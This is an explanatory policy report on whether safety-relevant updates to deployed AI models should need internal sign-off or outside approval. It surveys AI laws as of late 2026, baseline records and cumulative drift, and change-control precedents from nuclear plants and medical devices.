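# Internal sign-off or prior external review for safety-relevant updates to AI models

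## Model updates and who decides on them today

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep changing their chatbots and programming assistants after release. In the months that follow, engineers retrain the model, reword its instructions, adjust its filters and connect it to other software, often without changing the product's name. Most of these changes are harmless, but some weaken a protection that used to work or make the system more likely to help with something dangerous, and users are unlikely to notice at the time.

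An AI company's own staff nearly always decide whether a change to its models may be released. Industries whose products can kill people, such as nuclear power and aviation, have long had rules about which changes a firm may make alone and which first need an outside authority's consent. Engineers call this approval process change control. Whether AI developers should work under similar rules depends partly on what they change.

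### The kinds of update

A *model update* is any change to a released AI system that can alter its behaviour. People often use "model" to mean only the weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the system turns an input into an answer. The weights are only one part of the system people use, and developers can change any part of it.

The most familiar kind of update is further training of the weights. Developers show the model new examples or reward it for answers that people prefer. Training a model to stop refusing harmless questions about kitchen chemicals, for example, may also make it slightly more willing to explain how to make a poison gas.

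A model's standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, are easier to change. The developer places this text ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and can reword it in minutes without retraining the model. A new line telling the model to keep its answers short could lead it to omit a warning about combining two medicines.

Safety filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that check requests and answers for dangerous content. They typically give each text a danger score and block it if the score is above a cut-off. If chemistry students complain that too many of their questions are blocked and the developer raises the cut-off, some requests about nerve agents will also get through, even though the main model has not changed.

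New tools and permissions can make a model's mistakes more harmful, even if its judgement is no worse than before. A model that could only write text might gain the ability to run code, send email or spend money, and an error could then delete a customer's files.

Many services also run several models under one name, with *routing* software that selects which one answers each request. A developer can save money by sending more requests to a cheaper model. If that model is worse at recognising when a user is in a mental-health crisis, the service becomes less safe even though neither model has changed.

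The last component is the serving software, which runs the model on the developer's computers. Engineers change it to make answers faster or cheaper, and may not think of these changes as affecting the model's behaviour. But a version that saves memory by trimming long conversations could remove the user's opening instruction never to make a payment without asking.

A *safety-relevant update* is a model update that changes, or could plausibly change, how often the system does something harmful or how well its safeguards work. The definition includes plausible effects because someone has to classify an update before anyone has tested it. Whether an update qualifies depends on its effect rather than its size, so adding one sentence to a system prompt can qualify while a large rewrite of the billing code does not.

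Small changes in frequency also matter. If a service holds ten million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000, that is 100 cases a day. An update that raises the rate to three in 100,000 adds 200 more. Someone who read a thousand of the new conversations at random would have about a 3% chance of finding even one dangerous case, and so would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

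### Who can stop a release, and when

Six arrangements are possible, and the list below runs from the least outside control to the most.

1. *Internal sign-off alone.* The developer's own staff decide that an update may go out, and before release only they can stop it. Outsiders come in later, through general law. A customer can sue, or a consumer-protection agency can investigate, as the US Federal Trade Commission has begun to do with several AI companies according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

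2. *Notification afterwards.* The developer releases the update and then tells a regulator what it changed. Nobody outside can stop the release. The regulator gets a record and, if the law grants it the power, a chance to order the old version back. At ten million conversations a day, a notice that arrives two weeks late arrives after 140 million of them.

3. *Notification before.* The same notice goes in earlier. Whether an outsider can stop anything then depends on two details, a minimum wait between notice and release and a power to object during the wait. Where the regulator has both, it can halt the update, and its silence lets the update through. Where there is no wait, the developer can send the notice and release the update in the same minute, which leaves the regulator about where it was with a notice afterwards.

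4. *Advisory external review.* An outside body, perhaps a government institute or a hired testing firm, examines the updated system before release and reports what it found. The developer still decides. A reviewer can persuade, and can embarrass the developer if it is free to publish. The US government's testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, seems to have given up the second of these levers: it has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

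5. *Pre-approved change plan.* The developer describes a set of future changes, together with the tests that each must pass, and a regulator approves the plan once. The regulator can refuse or narrow the plan before any of the changes happen. After that the developer releases whatever fits the plan and passes its tests, and has to come back only with changes that fall outside it.

6. *Prior approval of each change.* The law forbids the release until the regulator consents. The regulator can stop any update by refusing, or simply by not having answered yet. The developer keeps a veto of its own, since nothing obliges it to release an update that the regulator has approved.

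The order follows legal power, not how closely updates are examined. An understaffed regulator with a veto may approve an update despite a problem that a well-equipped adviser would have caught.

### Review and approval

*External review* means that somebody outside the developer assesses the update. *Prior approval* means that the developer may not lawfully release the update until the outside reviewer agrees. Approval always involves some review, if only of paperwork, but an update can be reviewed without needing approval. This is the most important distinction here, and newspapers tend to blur it by calling any outside testing of AI models "vetting".

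If the outside body has not answered by the planned release date, the developer must wait under prior approval but may go ahead under a review. The US federal scheme of June 2026 is a review. It gives national security agencies a voluntary 30-day window with the most capable models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. A participating developer can therefore release its model once the window ends, whatever the agencies found.

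People also mistake registration for approval. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contact persons. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported facts change. The state office may require further information, but nothing in the statutory list concerns how a model behaves, and retraining the model does not change any item on it. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of 1,000 dollars a day. Illinois has a similar precondition, which DLA Piper (2026) quotes in its comparison of the state laws.

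### How other industries mix the arrangements

Regulated industries seldom treat every change the same way. If every change needed the regulator's consent, the regulator would have to review replacement screws and corrected typing errors, and urgent repairs would be delayed. But without any such requirement, a firm could turn an approved product into a different one a step at a time. So the rules require prior approval for some changes and notification for others, and leave the rest to the firm's own staff. Very often the firm itself decides which of its changes need prior approval, under what is called a *self-screening regime*. The weakness of such a regime is that the regulator may never look at a change that the firm has judged minor.

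Six industries have long experience with this. An American nuclear operator may alter its plant without prior approval unless the change meets criteria that require a licence amendment. A medical device maker first judges whether a change needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and for software it can ask the agency to authorise a plan of changes in advance. Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs and significant changes to them, though the American authority delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. Banks in the European Union that calculate their capital requirements with in-house models need their supervisor's permission for material changes to those models and must notify it of lesser ones. For changes in how a company manufactures an approved drug, the FDA's requirements range from prior approval to an entry in an annual report.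 American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards while the government runs crash tests, which the Associated Press contrasts with the lighter treatment of AI. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before it is sold.

None of these industries changes its product as often as an AI developer can change a system prompt. This limits what AI regulators can copy from them, most obviously arrangements that require an official to decide on each change.

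### The law in December 2026

AI laws have so far rarely required prior approval. The table covers the six sets of rules that matter most to large developers.

| Rules | Who classifies a change | Consent needed before release? | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer; a large one must publish how it decides | No, but a public report must appear before or with the release | 1 January 2026 |
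| New York, RAISE Act | The developer; a large one must publish how it decides | No, but the same kind of report applies, and a large developer needs a disclosure statement on file | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer; a large one must publish how it decides from 2028 | No, but the same kind of report applies, and a large developer needs a disclosure statement on file | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
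| EU rules for general-purpose models | The developer, under the Code of Practice if it has signed | No | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| US federal voluntary review | Unknown: the White House had not released the framework by September 2026 | No | Order of June 2026; framework final in August 2026 |
| China, filing system for generative AI | The developer for its updates; the regulator decides on the filing | In practice yes for a first public launch; less clear for later updates | 15 August 2023 |

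The three state laws share a design and much of their text. They cover *frontier models*, defined as broadly trained models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must publish a transparency report on its website. California's statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows the report to appear "before, or concurrently with" the release, and New York and Illinois use the same words. The laws set no waiting period and require no agency's approval, so the company itself decides whether to release. For smaller developers, the report covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent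 to which outside evaluators took part.

The assessments cover only *catastrophic risk*, which the statutes define as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. An update to a system prompt that made a chatbot careless about medicines could harm many users, one at a time, without ever being covered by such an assessment. A developer must publish a report only when someone outside the company gets to use the model. For models that it uses internally, a large developer sends the state a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months.

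These laws constrain internal sign-off to some extent through the *frontier AI framework*, a document in which a large developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy. The company writes the framework and must then follow it. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, point out that this makes the company's own commitments legally binding in California, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation. In New York, the maximum rises to three million for repeat violations. A developer that skips outside testing before an update therefore breaks the law if its framework promised testing for that kind of update, but not otherwise.

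*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says California trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. That is a fair description of the division of labour, but the state has no right to finish checking a particular update before users get it. New York is building more capacity for checking. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state office review companies' frameworks. The statute also lets that office add reporting and publication requirements by rule.

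In Illinois, registration and whistleblower protection start in January 2027, and the framework and yearly outside audit requirements start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly confirms the 2028 date for the framework. The clause on transparency reports in the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply from 2027, a year before large developers must publish their criteria for deciding which modified models need a report. The gap may not matter much, since California and New York require a framework from the same companies anyway.

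The European Union's rules apply to models that took at least 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Most leading developers have signed its Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply with the AI Act. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories should bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This external review is advisory, and developers make the case for their own exemptions. Companies that have not signed, including Meta, must show compliance in some other way. Under the Commission's guidelines, they can expect more requests for information, including about modifications over a model's whole lifetime. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to stop an update after release by requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

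Very little is public about the American federal review. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August 2026 that the official who confirmed the framework gave no details of its contents, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the text still unpublished in September. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure hacking ability. If so, they would not cover an update that weakened a filter against self-harm advice. Nobody outside government and the companies can tell whether the framework covers updates to released models or only new ones.

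The federal government later moved back towards internal sign-off. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the pact commits them to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, and outside audits. A committee of each company's board is to enforce repairs. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have promised minimum standards for the internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts, and it gives nobody outside the company a say over a release.

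China comes closest to prior approval. Its Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services open to the public that could sway opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so it works much like a licence. The rules for later updates are looser. A provider has ten working days to amend its filing after the filed details change, and the technical guidance asks providers to repeat the security assessment themselves after an important update. Providers largely decide which updates are important.

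## Recording what was approved, so that a change can be judged

Judging whether an update made a model less safe requires knowing how the model behaved before. Change control therefore starts from a *baseline*, a written description of the last approved version, together with its test results. Engineers and regulators compare each proposed change with this baseline. If it is out of date or incomplete, they can carry out every later step correctly and still reach the wrong decision.

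### A nuclear plant's safety report

Every American nuclear plant has a *licensing basis*, which consists of the requirements that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies to that plant and the operator's written commitments on how it will meet them. The main document is the final safety analysis report, which the operator submits when it applies for an operating licence. It describes the plant, the limits on its operation and the accidents that the designers analysed.

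Whether a change to the plant needs the NRC's approval depends on what this report contains. For example, a change needs approval if it would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already evaluates. An engineer who wants to replace a pump cannot apply that criterion without an accurate description of the existing pump and the accidents that involve it.

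Plants change over the decades, so since 1980 the NRC has required operators to update the report. The reactor rules in eCFR's *Updating Final Safety Analysis Reports* allow no more than 24 months between updates. Each update must include the changes the operator made without asking for approval, and the operator also sends the NRC a separate summary of those changes.

Under the NRC's internal guidance, the headquarters official responsible for each plant is supposed to review an update within 90 days, a job estimated to take about eight hours. *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, examined how well officials followed this guidance for recent updates from 21 plants. Officials had reviewed five of the updates within 90 days and another seven within a year, but took more than a year to review the other nine. They were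 also supposed to consider the changes that operators had made without approval, but only two of the 21 written reviews referred to those changes. Three others stated that the reviewer had not looked at them, and 16 did not mention the subject.

The officials regarded this review as a low priority. One thought a different headquarters group checked the changes made without approval, and another thought regional inspectors used the summaries for some other purpose. Among their superiors, a former director of the NRC's reactor office called the review a bookkeeping exercise, but a more senior manager considered it critical because without it the NRC could not know whether a plant still complied with its licensing basis.

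The San Onofre plant in California suggests that the senior manager was right. Its operator submitted six updates between 2001 and 2011, and the NRC could produce reviews of only two. A former regional official told the NRC's Office of the Inspector General that the operator had made many changes to its steam generators over 25 years that the updated report did not reflect. When the operator replaced the generators, it therefore compared the new ones with the old ones as they then stood. This is one official's account, and the Inspector General's office did not list the missing changes or find that they caused the new generators' later failure. But without a record of those changes, nobody could reliably measure how far the plant had moved from the design the NRC first licensed.

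A nuclear operator has two years to revise its report. An AI developer that updated a model every week would release about 100 versions in that time, so it would fall behind much sooner on the same schedule. Its release software would need to create the record automatically with each version, and someone would need to be assigned to read it.

### A baseline record for an AI model

The record for an AI model has to cover every component that an update can change, not only the weights. The table shows what such a record might contain, using invented entries and numbers for an imaginary chatbot.

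| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, which the company's safety committee approved on 3 March 2026; digital fingerprint of the weights file |
| Instructions | Full text of the system prompt, 1,140 words |
| Safety filter | Filter version 7; blocks any text with a danger score of 0.80 or more |
| Tools and permissions | Can search the web and run code; cannot send email or make payments |
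| Routing and serving | Large model answers 85% of requests, small model 15%; software trims conversations longer than 100,000 words |
| Dangerous requests | Refused 1,940 of 2,000, or 97.0% (95% interval: 96.2% to 97.7%) |
| Harmless requests | Wrongly refused 30 of 1,000, or 3.0% (95% interval: 2.1% to 4.3%) |
| Test conditions | Question set version 3; the settings of the program that graded the answers |
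| Known failures | Answered 24 of 200 dangerous requests when the tester spread them over several messages |

A *digital fingerprint* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor can use it to confirm that the version in use is the one the committee approved, even if a new version has the same name. The record contains the full system prompt because a summary could leave out an important sentence.

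The intervals show how much the scores could vary by chance. If the next version refused 96.7% of dangerous requests, the fall of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance, and the company would need a larger test to tell whether it was real. Without the interval, a manager might treat the fall as real, or dismiss a real fall as noise.

The list of permissions also shows how far the test results apply. The committee tested a model that could not send email, so the results are little guide to what the model would do with a customer's inbox. A developer that adds an email tool needs to run new tests, even though no existing score has changed.

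Known failures belong in the record for two reasons. First, if an engineer finds that the new version answers dangerous requests when a user spreads them over several messages, they can check whether the old version did the same. Second, a committee may have accepted that weakness because the model had few tools, and it can reconsider the decision when someone proposes to give the model more.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe a similar record in *Update Opacity*. They propose that, before deployment, a provider list the qualities that matter for a system, such as accuracy or security, and choose how to measure each. The measurements at any time *t* form a list of numbers, *m*(*t*), which the provider can compare with an earlier list. Ferrario and Hatherley say there is no single correct way to choose the measures, so the provider should write down the reasons for its choice. A written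 explanation would also make it harder for a company to quietly drop a test once the model starts doing badly on it.

### How small changes add up

Even an accurate record does not help if engineers compare an update with the wrong entry. Suppose the imaginary company allows an update to lower the refusal score for dangerous requests by at most 0.5 points. It then releases ten updates that each lower the score by 0.3 points. For simplicity, assume the tests measure the score exactly.

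| Update | Score after the update | Fall since the last release | Fall since the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 0.3, passes | 0.3, passes |
| 2 | 96.4% | 0.3, passes | 0.6, fails |
| 5 | 95.5% | 0.3, passes | 1.5, fails |
| 10 | 94.0% | 0.3, passes | 3.0, fails |

All ten updates pass if the engineers compare each one with the last release. But together the updates lower the score by 3 points, six times the 0.5-point tolerance, and the model now answers six in every 100 dangerous requests instead of three. If the engineers instead compared each update with the last approved version, they would catch this *cumulative drift* and stop the second update.

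A rule that lets each update score up to 0.5 points below the last release doesn't limit the total drop, so ten updates could lower the score by up to 5 points. Comparing each update with the approved version instead limits the total drop to 0.5 points, however many updates there are.

European banking rules forbid banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. An AI model's updates can add up to a material change without anyone being dishonest, because ten updates might come from ten teams that each made a reasonable change and did not know about the others.

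Ferrario and Hatherley's rule for disclosing updates uses the safer comparison. They write *t*₀ for the time of deployment and *t*ᵢ for the time of a later update, and ask the provider to tell users about the update if

Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*ᵢ)) > ε.

Δ measures the difference between the two lists of test results, and ε is a threshold that the provider sets in advance. The simplest version of Δ adds up the size of the change in every score. If the refusal score for dangerous requests fell by 0.3 points and wrongful refusals of harmless ones rose by 0.3, the total would be 0.6, which is above a threshold of 0.5 even though neither change is. This version also counts improvements, so a provider would have to announce an update that only made the model safer. That is reasonable for a rule about informing users, who may need to know about any large change. But a rule about approval would need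 to give more weight to deterioration, and Ferrario and Hatherley allow for this weighting.

After a few years, the current model will differ so much from the approved baseline that almost any update will exceed the threshold, and somebody will have to adopt a new baseline. If the engineers could do this themselves after each release, they would again be comparing each update only with the last release. So the baseline should change only when whoever approved the old one has seen a full evaluation of the new one and accepted the total change. In the example, the committee would have to agree that 94.0% is good enough for a model that it approved at 97.0%.

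The company also needs to keep the old version in working order, along with its filter and system prompt. Test questions go out of date, and scores on new questions can't be compared with scores on old ones. If the old version still runs, engineers can test both versions on the new questions.

### Heart devices and their supplements

Outside approval of each change does not necessarily prevent drift, since a regulator can make the same mistake as the engineers in the example. American regulation of high-risk medical devices offers some evidence of this. Before selling a new pacemaker, a manufacturer must get full FDA approval, which requires clinical trials. To change the device later, it applies for a *supplement* to that approval, and most supplements need no new data from patients.

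Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, reviewed the FDA's records of pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and similar heart devices from 1979 to 2012. They counted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. Many supplements concerned manufacturing, but 37% changed the device's design, or about 28 design changes per original approval. Manufacturers kept a typical approval active through successive supplements for 15 years.

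Rome and colleagues also examined 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012 that had gone through the FDA's 180-day route, which often handles significant design changes. Only 15 of them (23%) included new clinical data. A doctor could therefore be implanting a device that differed in dozens of ways from the one in the original trial.

Two of the best-known failures involved wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St Jude Medical's Riata. According to Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, both came to market as supplements to devices from the mid-1990s, each of which had 80 or more supplements by 2012. Hundreds of thousands of patients worldwide had received the wires before the recalls of 2007 and 2011, and investigators linked the wires to multiple deaths.

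The number of supplements alone does not show that the devices became less safe. Many changes were probably improvements, and a laboratory test may be enough to check a new battery. To look for a link with harm, Dubin and colleagues followed 373 high-risk devices of all kinds that the FDA first approved between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, these devices had 10,776 supplements, and 97 of the devices had been recalled at least once. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind of recall.

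This does not prove that the changes caused the recalls. When doctors use a device heavily, its maker may improve it more often, and more of its faults may come to light. Dubin and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA's database often gives too little detail to connect a particular recall with a particular change. Still, the finding is what one would expect if small changes sometimes added up to a dangerous one. Dubin and colleagues also found that 61% of design changes went through a faster route meant for minor changes, although faulty design was the most common cause of recalls.

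The FDA had approved in advance the supplements that led to the two faulty wires. An AI regulator that approved updates one at a time could make the same mistake. In the earlier example, a reviewer of the tenth update would see the score fall from 94.3% to 94.0% and might reasonably approve the update. If the developer also had to report the original 97.0%, the reviewer would see the whole decline.

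### What outsiders can find out

People outside the company usually cannot see its internal records, so they may not know that a model has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley focus mainly on this problem, and use the term *update opacity* for cases in which expert users cannot explain why a system answers a question differently than an earlier version did.

Users may be unable to judge a change to a model because the provider kept no usable record of what was approved, because users have no access to the record, or because they cannot make use of it. A doctor treating an emergency, for example, has no time to read 40 pages of test results.

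The main example is an imaginary AI system that advises hospital doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer them or wait. After eight months, the hospitals' scanners get new software and the provider retrains the system to suit it. The system's overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some patients over 75. Doctors who have learned when to trust the system do not know that its behaviour has changed, and the provider has broken no rule.

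The example shows why a baseline needs separate results for different groups of people, since an average can improve while the system gets worse for some of them. Broad safety grades can also hide changes. In one illustration, Ferrario and Hatherley divide accuracy into three levels, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. A system whose accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.91 would stay at the top level, although its error rate had more than quadrupled.

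They suggest a short notice on the doctor's screen saying which recommendations may have changed and for whom, with a link to a comparison. Auditors would get the full record. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment, so it does not show that such notices would improve doctors' decisions. Too many notices could easily make those decisions worse, so they want a threshold for sending them.

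AI developers also revise their safety frameworks, which the state laws require large developers to follow. A framework is part of the baseline for judging whether its developer handled an update properly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much of the change in these frameworks developers disclosed in their own announcements.

Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve from the twelve developers that published such frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. He compared twelve pairs of successive versions, covering 710 commitments. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, who had to act, how strong the obligation was or what threshold triggered it. For each material change, he asked whether a reader of the developer's changelog or blog post would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

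Eight of the pairs came with some account of the revision, and they contained 392 material changes. Developers clearly announced 140 of these, announced 134 only in part (for example, by saying that some procedures had changed without saying how), and did not mention the remaining 118. The share of undisclosed changes is therefore 30%, or 64% if partial announcements don't count as disclosure. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

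Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes to the frameworks across all twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the stricter count, developers failed to disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the figure of a twofold speed-up from a threshold for AI that accelerates research, but described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer changed the text of a file but kept the same web address or version label, and two of these included material changes.

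These figures depend on some difficult judgements. Versions of Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round of coding and ran the checks on it, although Anthropic's own framework was among those studied. Zhu settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the documents independently. The models' coding often differed from his on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but matched it much more closely on whether the developer had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is the more reliable of the two. The figures concern written promises and do not show how often developers change the models themselves without telling anyone.

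Current law does little to prevent silent revisions. California requires a large developer to publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy either requirement with a general description. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, and suggests that a marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic published a marked-up copy with one small revision. The copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries fully disclosed only three.

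A developer could publish a marked-up system prompt or a list of filter settings in the same way. Marking up the weights would not work, because retraining can slightly alter billions of numbers, and a reader could not tell from them how the model's behavior will change. For a retrained model, a useful list of changes has to consist mainly of test results for the old and new versions.

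## Deciding whether a change needs outside approval

Once a firm has an accurate baseline, it can compare a proposed change with that baseline and decide who must approve it. Engineers call this first decision *screening*. The firm's own staff usually make it, often before anyone has tested the change. A screening mistake is hard to notice because a change that staff wrongly treat as minor skips the later checks that might have revealed the mistake.

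Nuclear operators, medical device makers and banks all screen their own changes, under rules that leave them different amounts of room for judgement.

### Eight criteria for a nuclear plant

In the United States, section 50.59 of the federal energy regulations (10 CFR 50.59) governs changes to nuclear plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) sets out the procedure operators follow.

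Staff first check whether the change would alter the plant's technical specifications, which are operating limits and conditions written into its licence. If it would, the operator needs a licence amendment, however harmless the change is. At this stage, staff also check whether some other regulation already governs the change.

Next, engineers screen the change by deciding whether it would adversely affect a *design function*, the job that a part of the plant has to do. If they find no adverse effect, the operator may make the change without further evaluation. The engineers must record their reasons, in more detail for changes that matter more for safety. One operator wanted to add a flood outlet device. The rule could apply because the device would affect equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely, but the engineers concluded from their screening that it needed no fuller evaluation.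 NRC inspectors later read the record and agreed.

If the engineers do find a possible adverse effect, they write an evaluation against eight criteria. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident that the safety report already analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
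3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
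8. depart from a calculation method that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

The last criterion matters because an operator that can freely change its calculations can make almost any design look safe. A new method therefore needs approval unless the NRC has already accepted it for that use, or the operator changes only part of the old method and the results stay about the same or become more conservative.

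Very few changes lead to an amendment. NRC staff estimated in 2015 that operators carried out about 475 screenings a year for each reactor, about five of which led to an evaluation. Operators applied for about one amendment per site every ten years solely because of the eight criteria. Over a decade, a site with one reactor would therefore have about 4,750 screenings, 50 evaluations and one such amendment application.

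That last figure understates how often plants apply to the NRC, because it leaves out amendments that operators need when a change alters the technical specifications. It is also hard to interpret, because nearly all changes to a mature plant may really be minor, or engineers may redesign a change when they see that it would meet one of the criteria. Operators may also overlook some changes. At San Onofre, the operator failed to identify at least 14 changed calculation methods as needing an evaluation, according to the NRC (2016).

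People who work with the rule disagree about how clear it is. Some inspectors told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the industry's guidance, which the NRC endorses, was convoluted and did not clearly define a "more than minimal" increase. One of them, with over ten years' experience, had consulted the original rulemaking documents to find out what the phrase meant. The NRC branch in charge of the rule was unaware of these complaints and considered the guidance the best ever written on the subject.

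The rule has had the same eight criteria since 1999, but the NRC now wants to loosen it. The agency's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of reforms proposed in July 2026 following a presidential order, would make two changes. Operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that a modification would make an accident or malfunction at most minimally more likely. They could also change calculation methods without the NRC review now required, if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models and measuring the uncertainty in them.

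Numerical estimates could make the word "minimal" less arbitrary, but they are only as reliable as the risk model behind them. The change on methods shifts more responsibility to the operator, because the NRC would rely on the quality of the operator's checking programme instead of judging the method itself, as it does now.

Neither change appears to be in force. The public could comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

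### Medical devices and a sealed channel

American medical device makers apply a shorter test. Pacemakers and other high-risk devices need full approval, but most medium-risk devices reach the market through *510(k) clearance*, in which the maker shows the FDA that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Federal regulations require a new submission if a later change to the device "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in what the device is for.

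The maker decides whether a change meets that description. The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*, recommends that the maker start with a risk assessment that covers both intended and unintended effects and compares the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared. If the assessment suggests no submission is necessary, the maker still tests the device and reconsiders if the results are surprising. The maker then records its reasons in its own files, which the FDA normally sees only if it inspects the company or asks for them.

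Under separate guidance for software, a change that only strengthens security or only returns the software to the specification the FDA cleared usually needs no submission. A change that creates a new risk of serious harm usually requires one.

The phrase "could significantly affect" supports two readings. "Could" suggests that a maker should submit a change when in doubt, but "significantly" lets it argue that the possible effect is too small to matter. A submission takes staff time and can delay sales by months, so the maker has a financial reason to prefer the second reading.

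The best-known dispute over such a decision concerns the duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass through a patient's mouth to examine and treat the bile ducts. A wire in a narrow channel moves a small lever at the tip, called the elevator, which guides instruments into place. In many older models the channel was open, so hospital staff had to flush it clean after each patient. Olympus closed the channel with a rubber seal in its TJF-Q180V model. The seal was supposed to keep fluids out and so remove a difficult cleaning step.

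Olympus decided that the redesign did not require a new clearance and began selling the model in the United States in 2010. The FDA did not notice that the model lacked clearance until about four years later, and then asked for an application. Olympus applied in 2014, and hospitals continued to use the model while the agency considered the application.

By then patients had fallen ill. In 2012, doctors at a hospital in Rotterdam traced a drug-resistant infection in 22 patients to the new model and found the same strain of bacteria on the scope. Investigators took the tip apart and concluded that a fixed cap made it difficult to clean and that the seal might not be tight enough. In Seattle, a hospital linked at least 32 infections to duodenoscopes between 2012 and 2014, although investigators found no lapse in its cleaning. Some patients died, but many were already seriously ill, so it is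 hard to say how many deaths the infections caused. Olympus warned its European customers in early 2013 but did not give American hospitals a similar warning until 2015.

*Preventable Tragedies*, a January 2016 investigative report by Democratic staff of the US Senate's health committee, linked duodenoscopes with sealed channels to at least 25 outbreaks worldwide between 2012 and 2015, in which at least 250 patients became infected. That month the FDA cleared the Olympus model with a redesigned seal, and the company recalled about 4,400 scopes in the United States to replace the part. In 2018 an Olympus subsidiary pleaded guilty to failing to file required reports about infections and agreed to pay $85 million. The charges did not concern the earlier decision about clearance.

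The Senate report makes a strong case that Olympus and the FDA acted too slowly once patients were falling ill, but it is weaker evidence that the seal caused the infections. A count of outbreaks cannot show whether sealed scopes infected a larger share of patients than open ones, since the elevator has crevices that are hard to clean in either design. The seal was also only one of the suspected causes in Rotterdam. Replacing it did not solve the whole problem. In 2019, after the redesign, the FDA reported that up to about 5% of samples from cleaned duodenoscopes still contained bacteria that commonly cause disease.

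We also don't know whether a review in 2010 would have prevented the outbreaks. The FDA required a better seal before it cleared the model in 2016, but by then it knew about the infections. A reviewer in 2010 would have had only the company's laboratory tests and a plausible argument that the new design was easier to clean.

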